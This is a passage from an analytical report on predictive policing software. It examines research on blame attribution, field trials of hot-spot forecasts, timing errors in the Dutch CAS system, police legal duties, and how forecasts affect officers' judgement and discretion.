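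Lima and colleagues ran two online experiments in the United States, with 200 and 194 participants after attention checks. They used the cases of 100 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS had scored from 1 to 10 for risk. They converted scores up to 5 into recommendations to grant bail and higher scores into recommendations to deny it. Each participant read eight cases, four involving an AI program and four involving a human. In the first experiment, the program or the human advised a judge, who always followed the advice. In the second, the program or a human judge made the decision alone.

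Participants then rated statements about the adviser or decision-maker from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). One statement, for example, was that the adviser should be blamed for violating the defendant's rights. The main results were:

- Blame and the duty to pay compensation received the lowest ratings of all, and the ratings for humans and AI did not differ significantly.
- Humans received higher ratings for having the task, the authority, the skills and the obligation to supervise. Each of these differences was more than 0.2 points.
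- Human decision-makers received more praise than AI decision-makers, by 0.46 points. Advisers showed no such difference.
- Participants agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify the advice or decision. For advisers, they expected this slightly more of humans, by 0.17 points. For decision-makers, there was no significant difference.

People assigned the program less responsibility for the task than a human, but about as much blame. Lima and colleagues suggest this is because blame begins with a judgement about causes. People who see the program as a cause of the outcome may blame it even though it cannot deserve blame. This suggests that "the algorithm flagged the street" might be quite an effective excuse, because it directs attention to the program as a cause.

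The experiments do not show that the program took blame away from the judge. Participants in the first experiment rated only the adviser, not the judge who had followed the advice. These participants were also younger and more liberal than the American population. Almost 60% described themselves as liberal, compared with about a third of the public.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) describes research in which participants judged people who had made apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants held a decision-maker less responsible if an AI system had provided input, by about as much as if another person had given advice, even though they expected the algorithm to be less accurate in these fields.

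If the same is true of policing, people would excuse an officer who relied on a forecast about as much as one who relied on a colleague. But a complaints body can question the colleague and blame him if his advice was careless, which it cannot do with a forecast. Any blame the officer escapes may therefore fall on no one unless someone looks for the people who built and deployed the software.

Calling a tool "AI" may make people more likely to assign it responsibility. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports on an experiment about driving in which people divided responsibility between a driver and an AI assistant, but not between a driver and an instrument without AI. The result was the same whether the assistant spoke or only vibrated the steering wheel. People also gave the assistants more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones. The Dutch managers similarly credited CAS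 with the fall in burglaries.

An officer might therefore get more sympathy for following an AI forecast than for following an ordinary crime map, even if both had sent her to Parkweg and she had the same control over the stop. Researchers could test this by giving people the plasterer's story and changing only whether the instruction came from a crime map, a colleague, a forecast with reasons or a forecast without them. Participants would divide 100 points of blame among the officer, the intelligence officer, the commander and the developer. If the officer's share fell whenever the story mentioned an algorithm, and nobody else's rose by much, complaints bodies would have good reason to ask about the stop before hearing about the software.

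## When officers arrive too late

The plasterer was harmed by something an officer did, but police can also fail people by not being there. Suppose a family on Molenstraat comes home at six on a Thursday and finds the back door forced and the laptops gone. Their street was red on that day's map, but the patrol car did not drive through until half past four, after the burglar had left. The family asks why the police came too late to stop a burglary they had forecast.

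The police could have missed the burglar in other ways. The car might have been in a red cell on Parkweg while he broke into a house on a street with no colour. An officer might have seen Molenstraat on her list and decided not to go. Or someone at the station might have dropped the street from the list, so no patrol heard of it. The family loses its laptops in every case, but different people have to explain why the police missed the burglar.

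### Why one missed burglary proves little

Imagine a city of 10,000 cells in which the software flags 100. Each flagged cell has a 3% chance of a burglary during an eight-hour shift, and each of the others has a 0.1% chance. (These figures are invented.)

Flagged cells: 100 × 0.03 = 3 expected burglaries

Other cells: 9,900 × 0.001 = 9.9 expected burglaries

About 10 of every 13 burglaries happen in uncoloured cells, even though the forecast is exactly right and a red cell is 30 times as risky as an uncoloured one. A burglary in an uncoloured cell therefore does not show that the software made a mistake. A shift without a burglary in a red cell does not show it either, since 97 out of 100 red cells will have none.

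An officer who goes where the map tells her will also rarely be there at the right moment. A 15-minute visit takes up 1/32 of an eight-hour shift, so the chance that it coincides with a burglary in a 3% cell is:

0.03 × 1/32 = 0.00094, or about once in 1,000 shifts

A visit can still prevent a burglary that would have happened later. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, cite research showing that the effect of a patrol typically lasts only an hour or two after officers leave. If a 15-minute visit kept every burglar away while officers were there and for the next two hours, it would protect the cell for 28% of the shift and prevent about one burglary per 120 visits. That estimate is optimistic because some burglars will wait for the car to leave.

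If patrols prevent half the burglaries in the flagged cells, the police will record 1.5 instead of 3, and the software will seem to have forecast twice the true risk. Researchers can avoid this with a silent test, in which the software makes its forecasts as usual but patrols do not receive them.

### How the recorded time can mistime a patrol

The car may have reached Molenstraat late because its instruction gave the wrong hours. The intelligence officers at Waardenburg's station inferred that CAS recorded a burglary reported as "08:00 to 18:00" as happening at 08:00. If the burglar was equally likely to come at any time in that period, there is a 40% chance that he came before noon, a 40% chance that he came between noon and four, and a 20% chance that he came later.

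This choice can change where a car goes when a street has had several burglaries. In the following invented example, Molenstraat has had three:

| Reported interval | 08:00–12:00 | 12:00–16:00 | 16:00–20:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 to 18:00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 09:00 to 15:00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 13:00 to 17:00 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Total, spread evenly | 0.90 | 1.65 | 0.45 |
| Total, by start time | 2 | 1 | 0 |

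A manager with one car would send it in the morning if the software used the start of the interval in which each burglary could have happened, but in the early afternoon if it spread each burglary evenly over that interval. Spreading burglaries evenly assumes that every hour in the interval is equally likely, but burglars may prefer the hour after the neighbours leave for work. The intelligence officers' own spreadsheet used a weighted average of the intervals, and its times may also have been wrong.

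An officer who arrives within the hours she was given has done what her manager asked. She cannot see how the developers chose those hours, and they are responsible for the choice. They had to use some rule, and starting with a simple one was not necessarily careless. But once they had dismissed the intelligence officers' alternative, they needed a better reason for keeping their rule than their confidence in it. The national managers responsible for CAS could have ordered a comparison, and they share the blame if they heard about the problem and did nothing.

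### What the field trials found

The main trials of hot-spot forecasts took place between 2011 and 2018, with software that has since been discontinued, sold or renamed. They tested whether forecasts identify the right places and, separately, whether sending officers there reduces crime.

*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested PredPol's aftershock model in three Los Angeles police divisions over 510 days. A crime analyst and the software each chose 20 boxes, 150 metres on a side, and officers received one set at random each day. The two maps looked the same, and officers did not know which one they had. They were told to "get in the box" when they had time.

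The software's forecasts were more accurate than the analysts'. In the Southwest division, the software's boxes contained 46 of 986 crimes (4.7%) on days when patrols did not have its map. The analyst's boxes contained 2.1% on days when patrols did not have the analyst's map. In silent tests in two districts of Kent, the software's boxes contained 9.8% and 6.8% of crimes, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst's. But more than 90% of crimes still fell outside the software's boxes. In Southwest, only about one software box in 100 had a crime during a 12-hour shift.

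When officers did patrol the software's boxes in Southwest, the share of crimes inside them fell from 4.7% to 3.9%. Mohler and colleagues expected patrols to have this effect. But the fall means 38 crimes instead of 46, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Mohler and colleagues estimated the trial's best-known result, a 7.4% reduction in crime, from how the number of crimes in a division changed with the minutes officers spent in the boxes, not from comparing software days with analyst days. On software days, 1,000 more minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have about 58.

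But the trial randomized which map officers got, not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they were free, and they have more free time on days when fewer people call the police. Quiet days could therefore have more patrol time and less crime even if the patrols had no effect. The link between patrol time and lower crime was about half as strong on analyst days, but both estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference between the maps. In the Foothill division, where each map was in use for 62 days, police recorded 346 crimes on software days and 347 on analyst days. Five of the seven authors held stock in PredPol, and two of them had co-founded it, so an independent repeat of the trial would have been especially useful.

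In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tried a model their own staff had built to forecast property crime. According to RAND, the research organisation that evaluated the trial, some districts received maps of blocks forecast to be at high risk, while the others targeted places with recent property crime. Both groups used overtime for special operations. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014) found no statistical evidence that the forecasts reduced crime. Each group had only three districts, according to The Journalist's Resource, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also compared forecasts with ordinary hot-spot policing, so it cannot show what would have happened without either.

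The Philadelphia experiment with HunchLab, in which researchers rode along with patrols, also measured crime. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups. Officers in the first group heard about the flagged cells at roll-call. The second group also had a marked car dedicated to the cells, the third had an unmarked car instead, and the fourth carried on as usual.

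With marked cars, property crime in and around the flagged cells was 31% lower than in the districts that policed as usual, but the data were compatible with anything from a 73% fall to a 78% rise. There was too little crime to measure the effect well. On about 40% of days, a comparison district had no property crime during the eight-hour shift. The unmarked cars and roll-call announcements brought no clear reduction.

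The trial had its own problem with recorded times, because Ratcliffe and colleagues had to date each crime by when someone reported it. If a family reported a ten o'clock morning burglary at six in the evening, it was counted as happening two hours after the day patrol had ended. Property crime appeared to be 40% lower in the eight hours after the marked cars left, although this result was not statistically significant either. Ratcliffe and colleagues treat the drop as a possible lasting benefit of the patrols, but some of it could be burglaries that the patrols prevented during the day and that families would have reported in the evening.

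The strongest evidence that patrols in forecast areas can reduce crime comes from Pittsburgh, where Fitzpatrick and colleagues ran a year-long trial starting in November 2017. They divided each of the city's six police zones in half. Each week, officers received the hot spots in one half, while the researchers withheld those in the other. The halves switched roles the following week. Officers aimed to spend 15 minutes per shift in each hot spot. The patrolled hot spots had 24 fewer serious violent crimes than the others, a reduction of 25.3%.

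Only foot patrols had a statistically significant effect, though officers chose for themselves whether to walk or drive. The trial compared forecast places with and without extra patrols, so it shows that the patrols helped, but not that software chose better places than a sergeant would have. For places with long-running violence, the most accurate of the ten methods tested was a simple average of the past 12 months. The patrols prevented 24 crimes over about 24,000 visits, or roughly one crime per 1,000 visits.

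In 2023, the American news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 PredPol forecasts from 2018 for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. The check covered places that officers had not patrolled, so deterrence cannot explain the result. The forecasts may still have been better than chance, because other places may have had even less crime. But at that rate, an officer who visited 200 flagged places could expect a crime in at most one of them during the forecast period.

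In July 2026, the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* described the results of place-based forecasting as mixed. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) states that evaluations of tools such as PredPol have not shown that the tools prevent crime. However, it cites the Shreveport evaluation for this, and Shreveport did not use PredPol. The paper reports on a British workshop where 30 police officers, community representatives and academics repeatedly discussed whether a tool actually works. All three groups that rated hot-spot mapping considered it a medium risk, to be used only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks.

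### Who answers in each case

If a patrol reaches a flagged street too late, the reason for the delay matters more than the flag. An officer who was dealing with a serious road accident has a good explanation. If she spent two hours in a café instead, her supervisor can discipline her for neglecting the patrol without proving that she would have stopped a burglary. She probably would not have, because a single visit rarely prevents a crime. If she arrived when instructed but the time was wrong, the developers and managers responsible for the instruction have to explain the error.

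When a burglary happens elsewhere while the patrol is in a flagged cell, usually nobody is at fault. But someone may be at fault if a person calls for help and the nearest car stays where it is because of the forecast. In the Philadelphia trial, the dedicated cars answered calls inside their cells and could leave to back up other officers, but they were not available for ordinary calls elsewhere. Ratcliffe and colleagues acknowledge that response times outside the cells may have increased.

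Suppose a woman hears someone forcing her kitchen window. A car dedicated to patrolling a flagged cell is three minutes away, but a rule keeps it there, so the dispatcher has to send one that is 12 minutes away. She is reporting a burglary in progress, while the cell has only a 3% chance of a burglary at some point in the shift. The officer in the closer car may never have heard the call, and the commander who made the rule has to explain why that car did not go.

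If an officer ignores a flag and a burglary follows, the burglary alone does not show that the software was right or that she was wrong. When the forecast chance of a burglary is 3% and officers skip 100 such cells, about three will have a burglary however good the officers' reasons were. A supervisor should ask what she knew when she decided. She may have had a good reason, such as an arrest the night before, or she may just not have felt like going. If she just didn't feel like going, she is at fault even when no burglary follows, which is the result about 97 times out of 100. A supervisor who investigates only the burglaries will therefore miss most of the careless decisions and may punish a sensible one. He would learn more by reviewing a random sample of skipped visits, provided officers record their reasons.

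An officer cannot answer for a forecast that nobody passed on to her. Intelligence officers at the station Waardenburg studied cut the weekly list from about 56 locations to two. If each of the 54 dropped locations had a 3% chance of a burglary that week, at least one would be burgled in about four weeks out of five. So the police should expect someone to eventually find a dropped forecast that came true. The intelligence officers should be able to say what rule they used to shorten the list, and the managers who wanted it shortened should have asked for that rule.

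The family may have a fair complaint if staff dropped Molenstraat because they found it boring. But the family could not show that this caused the loss of their laptops. In Philadelphia, just telling officers about flagged cells at roll call did not measurably reduce crime.

### When police have a legal duty to prevent harm

Most late patrols break no law. In Europe, the main test comes from *Osman v United Kingdom*, a 1998 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. A teacher had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and after months of warning signs he shot the boy and killed his father. The court held that police violate the right to life if they knew, or ought to have known, that someone else's crime posed a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life, and failed to take reasonable steps that might have avoided it. It added that this duty must not put an impossible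 or disproportionate burden on the authorities. It found that the British police had not violated the right to life.

The same test applies in the Netherlands, which is also a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. A burglary forecast for Molenstraat would almost certainly not meet it. Burglars who enter empty houses rarely threaten anyone's life, and a forecast covering dozens of homes does not identify a person at risk.

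A forecast's low probability might be less of an obstacle than it seems. In *Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Trust* (2012), the UK Supreme Court accepted that a psychiatric patient faced a real and immediate risk of suicide, although estimates of that risk ranged from 5% to 20%. A forecast could give a similar probability of serious violence for a whole cell, but it would not show whose life was in danger.

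A forecast could be part of what the police know about a risk when they also have information about a specific person. Suppose a woman on Parkweg reports that her former partner has threatened to kill her, and the software has flagged her cell for violence for weeks. Her report identifies her and the threat, so the police would have to take it seriously even without the forecast. The flag might strengthen her case slightly, for example if it should have prompted an officer to look through recent reports from the street. This is an inference from the *Osman* test, since the case did not involve forecasting software.

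The duty covers what the police "ought to have known", so a force cannot escape it just because an intelligence officer left the woman's report out of a briefing and the patrol never heard about it. Leaving out a red square that contains no information about a particular person is much less likely to have legal consequences.

In England and Wales, negligence claims are even harder to win. In August 2009, Joanna Michael called the emergency number and said her former partner had attacked her and was coming back. The call reached a neighbouring force, which passed it to South Wales Police without mentioning a threat to kill her. South Wales Police gave it a lower priority, and by the time officers arrived, he had killed her. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled by five to two that the police had not owed her a duty of care in negligence. Her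 family could still pursue a claim based on the right to life.

If a direct call for help did not create that duty, a red square on a forecast map would not either. The law makes exceptions when police take responsibility for protecting a particular person or make the danger worse. Suppose a sergeant promises a resident that a car will guard her house all afternoon, so she cancels the locksmith. If he then sends the car to a flagged street instead, she might have a claim, but it would depend on his promise, not the forecast.

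American constitutional law gives residents even less protection. In *Castle Rock v Gonzales* (2005), Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her estranged husband. After he took their three daughters, she repeatedly asked the police to enforce the order. They did not, and he killed the children. The US Supreme Court ruled by seven to two that she had no constitutional right to the order's enforcement. A resident whose only evidence is a forecast would have a far weaker case. State law, however, can create duties that the federal constitution does not.

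### When "the algorithm sent us elsewhere" is an answer

The woman at the kitchen window is unlikely to win a negligence case, but she can still ask why the police took 12 minutes. If they answer that the algorithm sent them elsewhere, that explains the delay only if the nearest car was in a flagged cell because of the forecast and would otherwise have come sooner. The police need records to show this. Philadelphia's cars had no automatic location system during the trial, so Ratcliffe and colleagues could not measure exactly how long the cars had spent in the cells. At a station like the Dutch one, someone would first have to check whether the street on the briefing slide had come from the software.

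The explanation excuses the officer if she followed a reasonable order and did not know that anyone nearby needed her more urgently, but not if she heard the call, was free to respond and stayed in her cell because the forecast marked it red. In that case, she knew about a burglary in progress and chose to wait for a predicted one that probably would not happen.

If an officer arrived late because her orders kept her in the forecast cell, the commander is accountable for the delay. He should be able to say how much longer people now wait for help and what the patrols achieve in return. He is harder to excuse if staff warned him that the forecasts gave the wrong hours, or if he never checked whether response times had changed. Pittsburgh's officers largely avoided this conflict by patrolling hot spots between emergency calls, and they still averaged about 35 minutes a day in each one.

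## Over-reliance and the loss of police autonomy

Suppose an officer parks on Parkweg at the start of every late shift for a month because the street is red on the forecast map. Her supervisor can see from the patrol log that she follows the forecasts, but he would have to know why she goes there to judge whether she relies on them too much.

Over-reliance means following a forecast further than its accuracy and the user's other information warrant. The officer relies on the map too much if she still treats Parkweg as her most urgent street after hearing that colleagues arrested the area's only active burglar last night. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Researchers have documented this bias mostly in aviation and health care. It can lead people to follow advice despite clear signs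 that it is wrong, as an officer would if she waited for car burglars on a street closed to cars.

Other officers might park in the same place for different reasons. An officer with justified trust goes because the forecasts have a good record and she has no newer information, so she would go elsewhere once she heard about the arrest. An obedient officer goes because her sergeant ordered her to, and may think the software is useless. An officer with selective trust believes the map only when it matches what she already thinks. She has always considered Parkweg a bad street, and would ignore the map if it flagged a street she considers quiet.

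*Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) says that an explanation should ideally help police decide whether to follow, reject or cross-check a computer's advice. A supervisor who only counts how often officers follow forecasts cannot tell whether the officers are making that decision.

### What police could lose

An officer loses some autonomy if she has less discretion. The police profession loses some if officers no longer learn how to read a neighbourhood. A police force loses some if it cannot inspect, change or give up its software without the supplier's help.

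A police force can lose discretion over patrols, control of its software, or local knowledge and still keep the other two. In the Los Angeles trial of PredPol, officers visited the flagged boxes when they had time, so they kept much of their discretion, but the software belonged to a company that kept its code secret. The Dutch police wrote CAS themselves, but managers in Groningen-Noord set aside whole shifts for forecast work, which left officers less discretion. An officer under strict orders may still know her district better than anyone else at the station.

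A police department that uses a supplier's software has no say in whether the supplier sells the product or goes out of business. Azavea sold HunchLab, the software used in the Philadelphia experiment, to ShotSpotter (now SoundThinking) in 2018. By contrast, the Dutch police decided to phase out CAS after one of their regular evaluations, according to the Algorithm Register, and they did not need a supplier's agreement.

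A force that buys forecasts can protect itself by keeping analysts who can test them and compare them with a simple map of past crime. If the map does at least as well as the software, as a simple average did for long-running violence in Pittsburgh, the force can stop paying for the software.

### The erosion argument

Losing a supplier would be obvious to everyone, but officers could lose their own judgement so gradually that nobody noticed. The argument that forecasts have this effect runs as follows:

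1. Officers follow forecasts they cannot check.
2. Officers who follow forecasts practise their own judgement less.
3. With less practice, they lose skill and confidence.
4. Without skill and confidence, they cannot contest a forecast.
5. So the more police rely on forecasts, the less officers can set and defend their own decisions.

If the argument is right, the process reinforces itself, because officers who cannot contest forecasts have little choice but to follow them. But the first four steps are claims about what happens in police forces, and there is little evidence for them. Galis, Gundhus and Vradis (2025) write in *Critical Perspectives on Predictive Policing* that very little is known about how police adopt big data and what the consequences are.

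### An experiment with Dutch officers

The best test of whether officers simply follow a computer's advice is *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen. They sent an online survey to about 400 Dutch street-level officers in May 2021, and 124 completed at least one scenario. Each scenario described a crime that had just happened (a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing), and officers had to choose one of two positions from which to help seal off the area. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of the positions. The scenarios did not involve hot-spot maps.

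The experiment varied two things at random. The advice either matched or contradicted what officers would normally think, which the researchers had established in interviews. For example, officers had said that people who rob cash machines nearly always escape by fast car on the highway, so advice to go to the place near the highway matched their judgement. The advice also came either with a short reason or without one. Officers then rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. The averages, based on 294 completed scenarios, were:

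| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice contradicted officers' judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice matched officers' judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

In the statistical model, matching advice received 0.38 points more trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.62. The estimated effect of explanations was 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from a small decrease to a 0.4-point increase.

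Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports what they already believe, rather than to automation bias. Even contradictory advice scored well above the midpoint of 4, so their statement that officers only trust advice that confirms what they thought is too strong. One comparison may also be flawed, because among officers who received no explanation, those given matching advice had somewhat more trust in technology in general. The researchers point out that the advice itself may have caused this.

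The effect on officers' behavior seems to have been small. Each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds of following the advice, though the true figure could be from 1% to 62%. An increase of 0.38 points would therefore raise the odds by about 10%, so an officer who would otherwise follow the advice 70% of the time would follow it about 72% of the time. This calculation includes only the effect through trust, so the full effect of matching advice could be larger.

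Trusting advice more when it matches one's own judgement can also be quite reasonable. Suppose an officer is 80% sure that the robbers will take the highway. She thinks it equally likely that the software is good, meaning that it picks the right place nine times in ten, or that it is no better than tossing a coin. If it recommends the highway, she can work out how likely it is to be good:

Chance that good software recommends the highway: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

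Chance that a coin toss recommends the highway: 0.5

Chance that the software is good: 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5) = about 60%

If it recommends the other place, the same calculation gives 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5), or about 34%. So she should trust the software more when it agrees with her, provided she really is right 80% of the time. If her own judgement is no better than chance, she learns nothing about the software from its agreement.

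The experiment could not distinguish this reasonable trust from bias, because the scenarios had no known right answer. It also could not show how often the advice changed an officer's choice. Another group of officers received no advice and could have helped to show this, but Selten and colleagues excluded that group from their analysis because it did not test their hypotheses.

The result for explanations is also limited. In the robbery scenario, for instance, officers read that robbers often flee by the highway, which they already knew. A patrol instruction that mentioned two burglaries in the past nine days might affect them differently. Even a useful explanation might leave average trust unchanged, because it should make officers trust good advice more and bad advice less.

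A related experiment looked at prejudice instead of professional judgement. According to Selten and colleagues, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that public-sector decision-makers were more likely to trust an algorithm's advice when it fitted their existing stereotypes, which they call selective adherence. If officers do the same with hot-spot maps, an officer who distrusts the residents of Parkweg will follow the map when it shows Parkweg in red and ignore it when it does not.

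Neither experiment rules out automation bias in the future. Selten and colleagues note that the bias occurs mainly in fields that have long used highly reliable systems, whereas AI advice is fairly new to street-level work. An officer who has seen many forecasts come true may start to check them less.

### Officers who ignore forecasts

Outside experiments, many officers have not followed forecasts even when their superiors wanted them to. Patrol officers in Philadelphia complained that the forecast cells were in the wrong places, and British police doubted the data. In one German state, software estimates the burglary risk of each neighbourhood of about 400 households every week. Headquarters gives local units almost no instructions on using the forecasts, partly so that officers do not feel the software controls their work. The units often do nothing with the forecasts.

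Evidence that officers ignore forecasts weakens the claim that they follow them blindly, but it does not show that they judge forecasts well. An officer with ten emergency calls waiting may ignore the map without considering it. If the forecast is well tested and she has no newer information, ignoring it can be as much of a mistake as following a bad one.

Over-reliance can arise even when no one trusts a map too much. The Dutch managers kept following their intelligence officers' advice after the officers had stopped using CAS. The managers trusted the department, so a survey asking whether they trusted algorithms would have missed the problem.

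### Following a forecast without believing it

Police forces can also use end-of-shift reports to make officers follow forecasts they do not believe. A Dutch officer called Jay told Waardenburg that officers confirmed in these reports that they had been to the flagged area.

Once a manager asks for such a report, an officer has a reason unrelated to burglary to visit the cell. The visit takes a quarter of an hour and protects her from criticism, whether or not she trusts the forecast, and if nothing happens there, her report is complete. If she decides that another street needs her more, she has to defend that decision, which would be much harder after a burglary in the cell.

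Marciniak (2022), in *Algorithmic policing*, found a similar fear in an English force whose software scored people instead of places. The seven officers he interviewed in 2018 questioned the scores and weighed them against other priorities, so they kept their discretion. But they feared having to answer for not using a score if something happened later. These officers were early and active users, so their colleagues may have felt differently.

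An officer who cannot interpret a forecast may worry that she will be blamed if she ignores it and it comes true. She still has formal discretion, but she would take a personal risk by using it.

Managers also learn very little from the end-of-shift report. An officer who watched the street for 15 minutes, one who drove through without slowing down and one who never went could all write that they had seen nothing. A location tracker would show that the third officer never went, but not whether the second had looked at anything. A manager who sees that officers visited every flagged cell might conclude that they trust the forecasts, although most of them may only want to avoid questions.

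A better report would record whether the officer followed the forecast, rejected it or checked it first, and why. She could write, for example, that she had skipped Molenstraat because of last night's arrest. This would help only if managers accepted a good reason for skipping a cell as readily as they accepted a visit to it. Otherwise, officers would soon learn to write that they had followed the forecast.

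### Practice, skill and the ability to object

The erosion argument also requires that officers who follow forecasts practise their own judgement less. *Digitizing crime* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) offers some support, based on about 300 hours of fieldwork with a Dutch police team. Officers traditionally tried to understand the people in a neighbourhood, such as a boy whose older brother was drawing him into crime. One officer, Ronald, explained that residents who trust the police start to tell them what happens in private. After CAS arrived, officers drove through flagged areas to see which front doors had bad locks, instead of stopping to talk to the families there.

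Waardenburg and colleagues think this happened because CAS describes crime by features of places, which draws attention to buildings and streets. Their findings were preliminary and did not include a count of conversations before and after the system arrived. Judging a lock also takes skill, so the officers may have been practising a different kind of judgement rather than less of it. But an officer who no longer talks to families will hear less about the boy and his brother, and she cannot learn about them by inspecting locks.

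How much practice officers lose also depends on how long they spend in flagged cells. A 15-minute visit leaves plenty of time for other police work, but an officer who spends whole shifts there has fewer chances to decide for herself where to go.

The claim that officers then lose skill is the least certain part of the argument. Neither the Dutch fieldwork nor the Philadelphia ride-alongs tested officers' skill before and after forecasts were introduced. Research on automation bias in aviation and health care shows that people make new kinds of mistakes when they use automated advice, but this does not prove that they become worse at working without it.

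A police force could test whether using forecasts weakens officers' own ability to predict burglaries. Before introducing the software, it would ask officers to mark the cells where they expect burglaries, as the Nottinghamshire officers marked hot spots. Two years later, the same officers would do it again without seeing the forecasts. If their accuracy had fallen relative to that of officers at a similar station without the software, this would be fairly good evidence that they had lost skill. A station where many experienced officers had retired would need a separate comparison, since it could lose skill for reasons unrelated to forecasts.

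The harm would also depend on which skill officers had lost. Judgement-based maps did so badly in Northern Ireland that officers who got worse at finding hot spots might not be losing much. It would be more serious if they could no longer calm an argument, notice that a resident was frightened or tell a plasterer from a burglar, because a forecast cannot do any of this for them.

Officers who work with forecasts do not always lose confidence in their own judgement. The Dutch intelligence officers worked with CAS more closely than anyone else at their station, and they came to trust their own analysis more. Their frustration with forecasts they could not check led them to practise their judgement.

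Officers can lose the ability to contest a forecast without losing any skill. The intelligence officers who questioned CAS's burglary times had an alternative, and the patrol officers who objected to the suspect on the briefing slide knew the man. The data scientists and the commander dismissed their objections anyway. More training or confidence would not have helped these officers, because they needed the reasons behind the advice and someone with the authority to consider their objections.

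The evidence therefore better supports a shorter version of the erosion argument, in which officers cannot contest forecasts because nobody gives them the reasons or has to answer their objections. This can happen in the first week after a force introduces the software, long before anyone's skill could decline. A force can also fix this problem faster than it could restore a lost skill.

### Berlin and Amsterdam

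Albert Meijer, Lukas Lorenz and Martijn Wessels compared how police in Berlin and Amsterdam used similar forecasting systems. According to a summary by Selten and colleagues, the Dutch police treated their system as a "helping hand", while German officers found it harder to depart from the recommendations. Meijer and his co-authors attributed the difference to each organisation's culture and established ways of working.

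The two cities used different software, which could explain part of the difference. The four Dutch pilot teams are a useful check because they all used CAS. Even so, officers had much more discretion in Enschede, which let them decide how to respond, than in Groningen-Noord, which gave them orders.

Local units in another German state often ignore their forecasts, so Berlin's stricter approach is not universal in Germany. Officers' freedom depends largely on what managers order, what they ask officers to record and how they respond when an officer does something else.

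### The abstract police

Police rely more on computers than they used to, and forecasts are only one example. Jan Terpstra, Nicholas Fyfe and Renze Salet introduced the term "abstract police" in 2019, after comparing reforms in the Netherlands and Scotland. They argue that policing has become more distant, formal and impersonal, and that officers depend more on information from systems and less on what they learn directly from people. Both countries had centralised their police, and officers covered larger areas and had to follow standard procedures more closely.

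Terpstra and Salet later applied the idea to CAS. They argue that its risk map competes with the knowledge of community officers, who work in a fixed neighbourhood, and helps turn their work into an office job. In the past, such an officer might have decided to visit Parkweg because a resident told her about a stranger trying door handles. With the map, a colleague who has never been to the street can decide when someone goes there.

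The thesis covers much more than forecasts, so withdrawing CAS would not necessarily reverse the trend. For example, no forecast is involved when Scottish officers tick boxes about a stolen bin instead of spending two hours with its owner. Terpstra and his colleagues also present the abstract police as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified picture to compare with real forces, so a particular force may fit only some parts of it.

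One district in the German state that forecasts burglary by neighbourhood does not fit this pattern well. When the software flags an area there, neighbourhood officers sometimes walk through it, warn residents and ask them to report anything suspicious. Prevention staff take a van to the market square to show examples of burglar-proof windows and locks. The Dutch officers, by contrast, looked at front doors from a car.

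The instruction that accompanies a forecast probably explains much of this difference. An officer can carry out an order to be on Parkweg between one and five without leaving her car. If the order is to ask six households about their back doors, she has to talk to the residents, and she may learn something that was not in the software's data.

### Whether officers should have less discretion

Limiting officers' discretion can also be beneficial, because they can use it badly. Selten and colleagues point out that discretion lets officers use experience, local knowledge and sympathy, but that researchers have also linked it to discrimination and corruption. Suppose an officer spends her free time on every shift driving around one estate because she dislikes its residents. A forecast that sent her to the streets with the most burglaries would make her patrols less arbitrary, and the residents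 would be better off.

This is a good argument for giving officers less freedom to choose where they patrol, provided the forecast is sound. But officers in the Dutch experiment trusted advice less when it contradicted their own judgement. If an officer's judgement is biased, a fair forecast will often contradict her, so she is likely to trust it less, while a biased forecast that agrees with her will seem convincing. Selective trust can therefore help officers reject faulty advice, but it can also keep fair advice from correcting them.

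A manager could solve this by ordering the officer to follow the forecast. She would then spend less time on the estate, but she would still have to go to Molenstraat after the burglar's arrest. To avoid that, the manager could let her depart from the forecast if she recorded a specific reason, such as an arrest or a closed road, rather than a general one such as "it's a bad area".

Even a strict rule of this kind would control only where she goes. Once she is on Parkweg, she still decides whether to stop the plasterer, and a biased officer can do more harm with that decision than with her choice of street.

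Another reply to the argument for less discretion is that someone else may exercise it instead. Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, found that data professionals in the Dutch police also exercise discretion. Managers and intelligence officers make choices that affect where patrols go, too. When a force buys its software, the supplier makes some of these decisions.

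A data scientist's choices affect more people than a patrol officer's do. If an officer avoids a street out of prejudice, its residents get fewer patrols during her shifts. If a data scientist chooses a variable that wrongly raises the scores of streets with many one-parent households, the error affects such streets all over the country until someone finds it.

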